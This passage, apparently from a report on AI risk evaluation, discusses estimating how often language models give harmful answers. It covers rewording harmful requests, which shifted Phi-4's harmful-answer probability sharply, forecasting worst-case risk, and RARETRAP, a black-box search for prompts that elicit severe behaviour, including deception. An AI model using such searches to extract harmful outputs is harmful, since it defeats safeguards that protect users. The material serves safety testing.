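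Even a precise estimate for one prompt is little help in predicting the result for another. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more persuasive, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19%.

One study used risk estimates from many prompts to forecast the highest risk among new ones. It split 7,725 reworded requests at random, and estimates from 30% of them predicted the risk in the remaining 70% well. Of the methods compared here, this comes closest to giving an upper limit on risk in new scenarios. But the rewordings in both groups came from the same 309 requests, so the test was easier than predicting behaviour on entirely new subjects. The method also doesn't guarantee that the true risk will be below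 the forecast 95% of the time.

Evaluators without access to a model's weights can instead use RARETRAP, introduced in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). It searches for prompts that cause increasingly severe behaviour while tracking how likely those prompts are under a stated distribution. This lets a tester estimate how common the severe cases are, rather than only show that they exist. The paper reports severe cases in all the models tested, but it tested the two frontier models only for over-generation, so the results don't show how well the method would find deception in such models.
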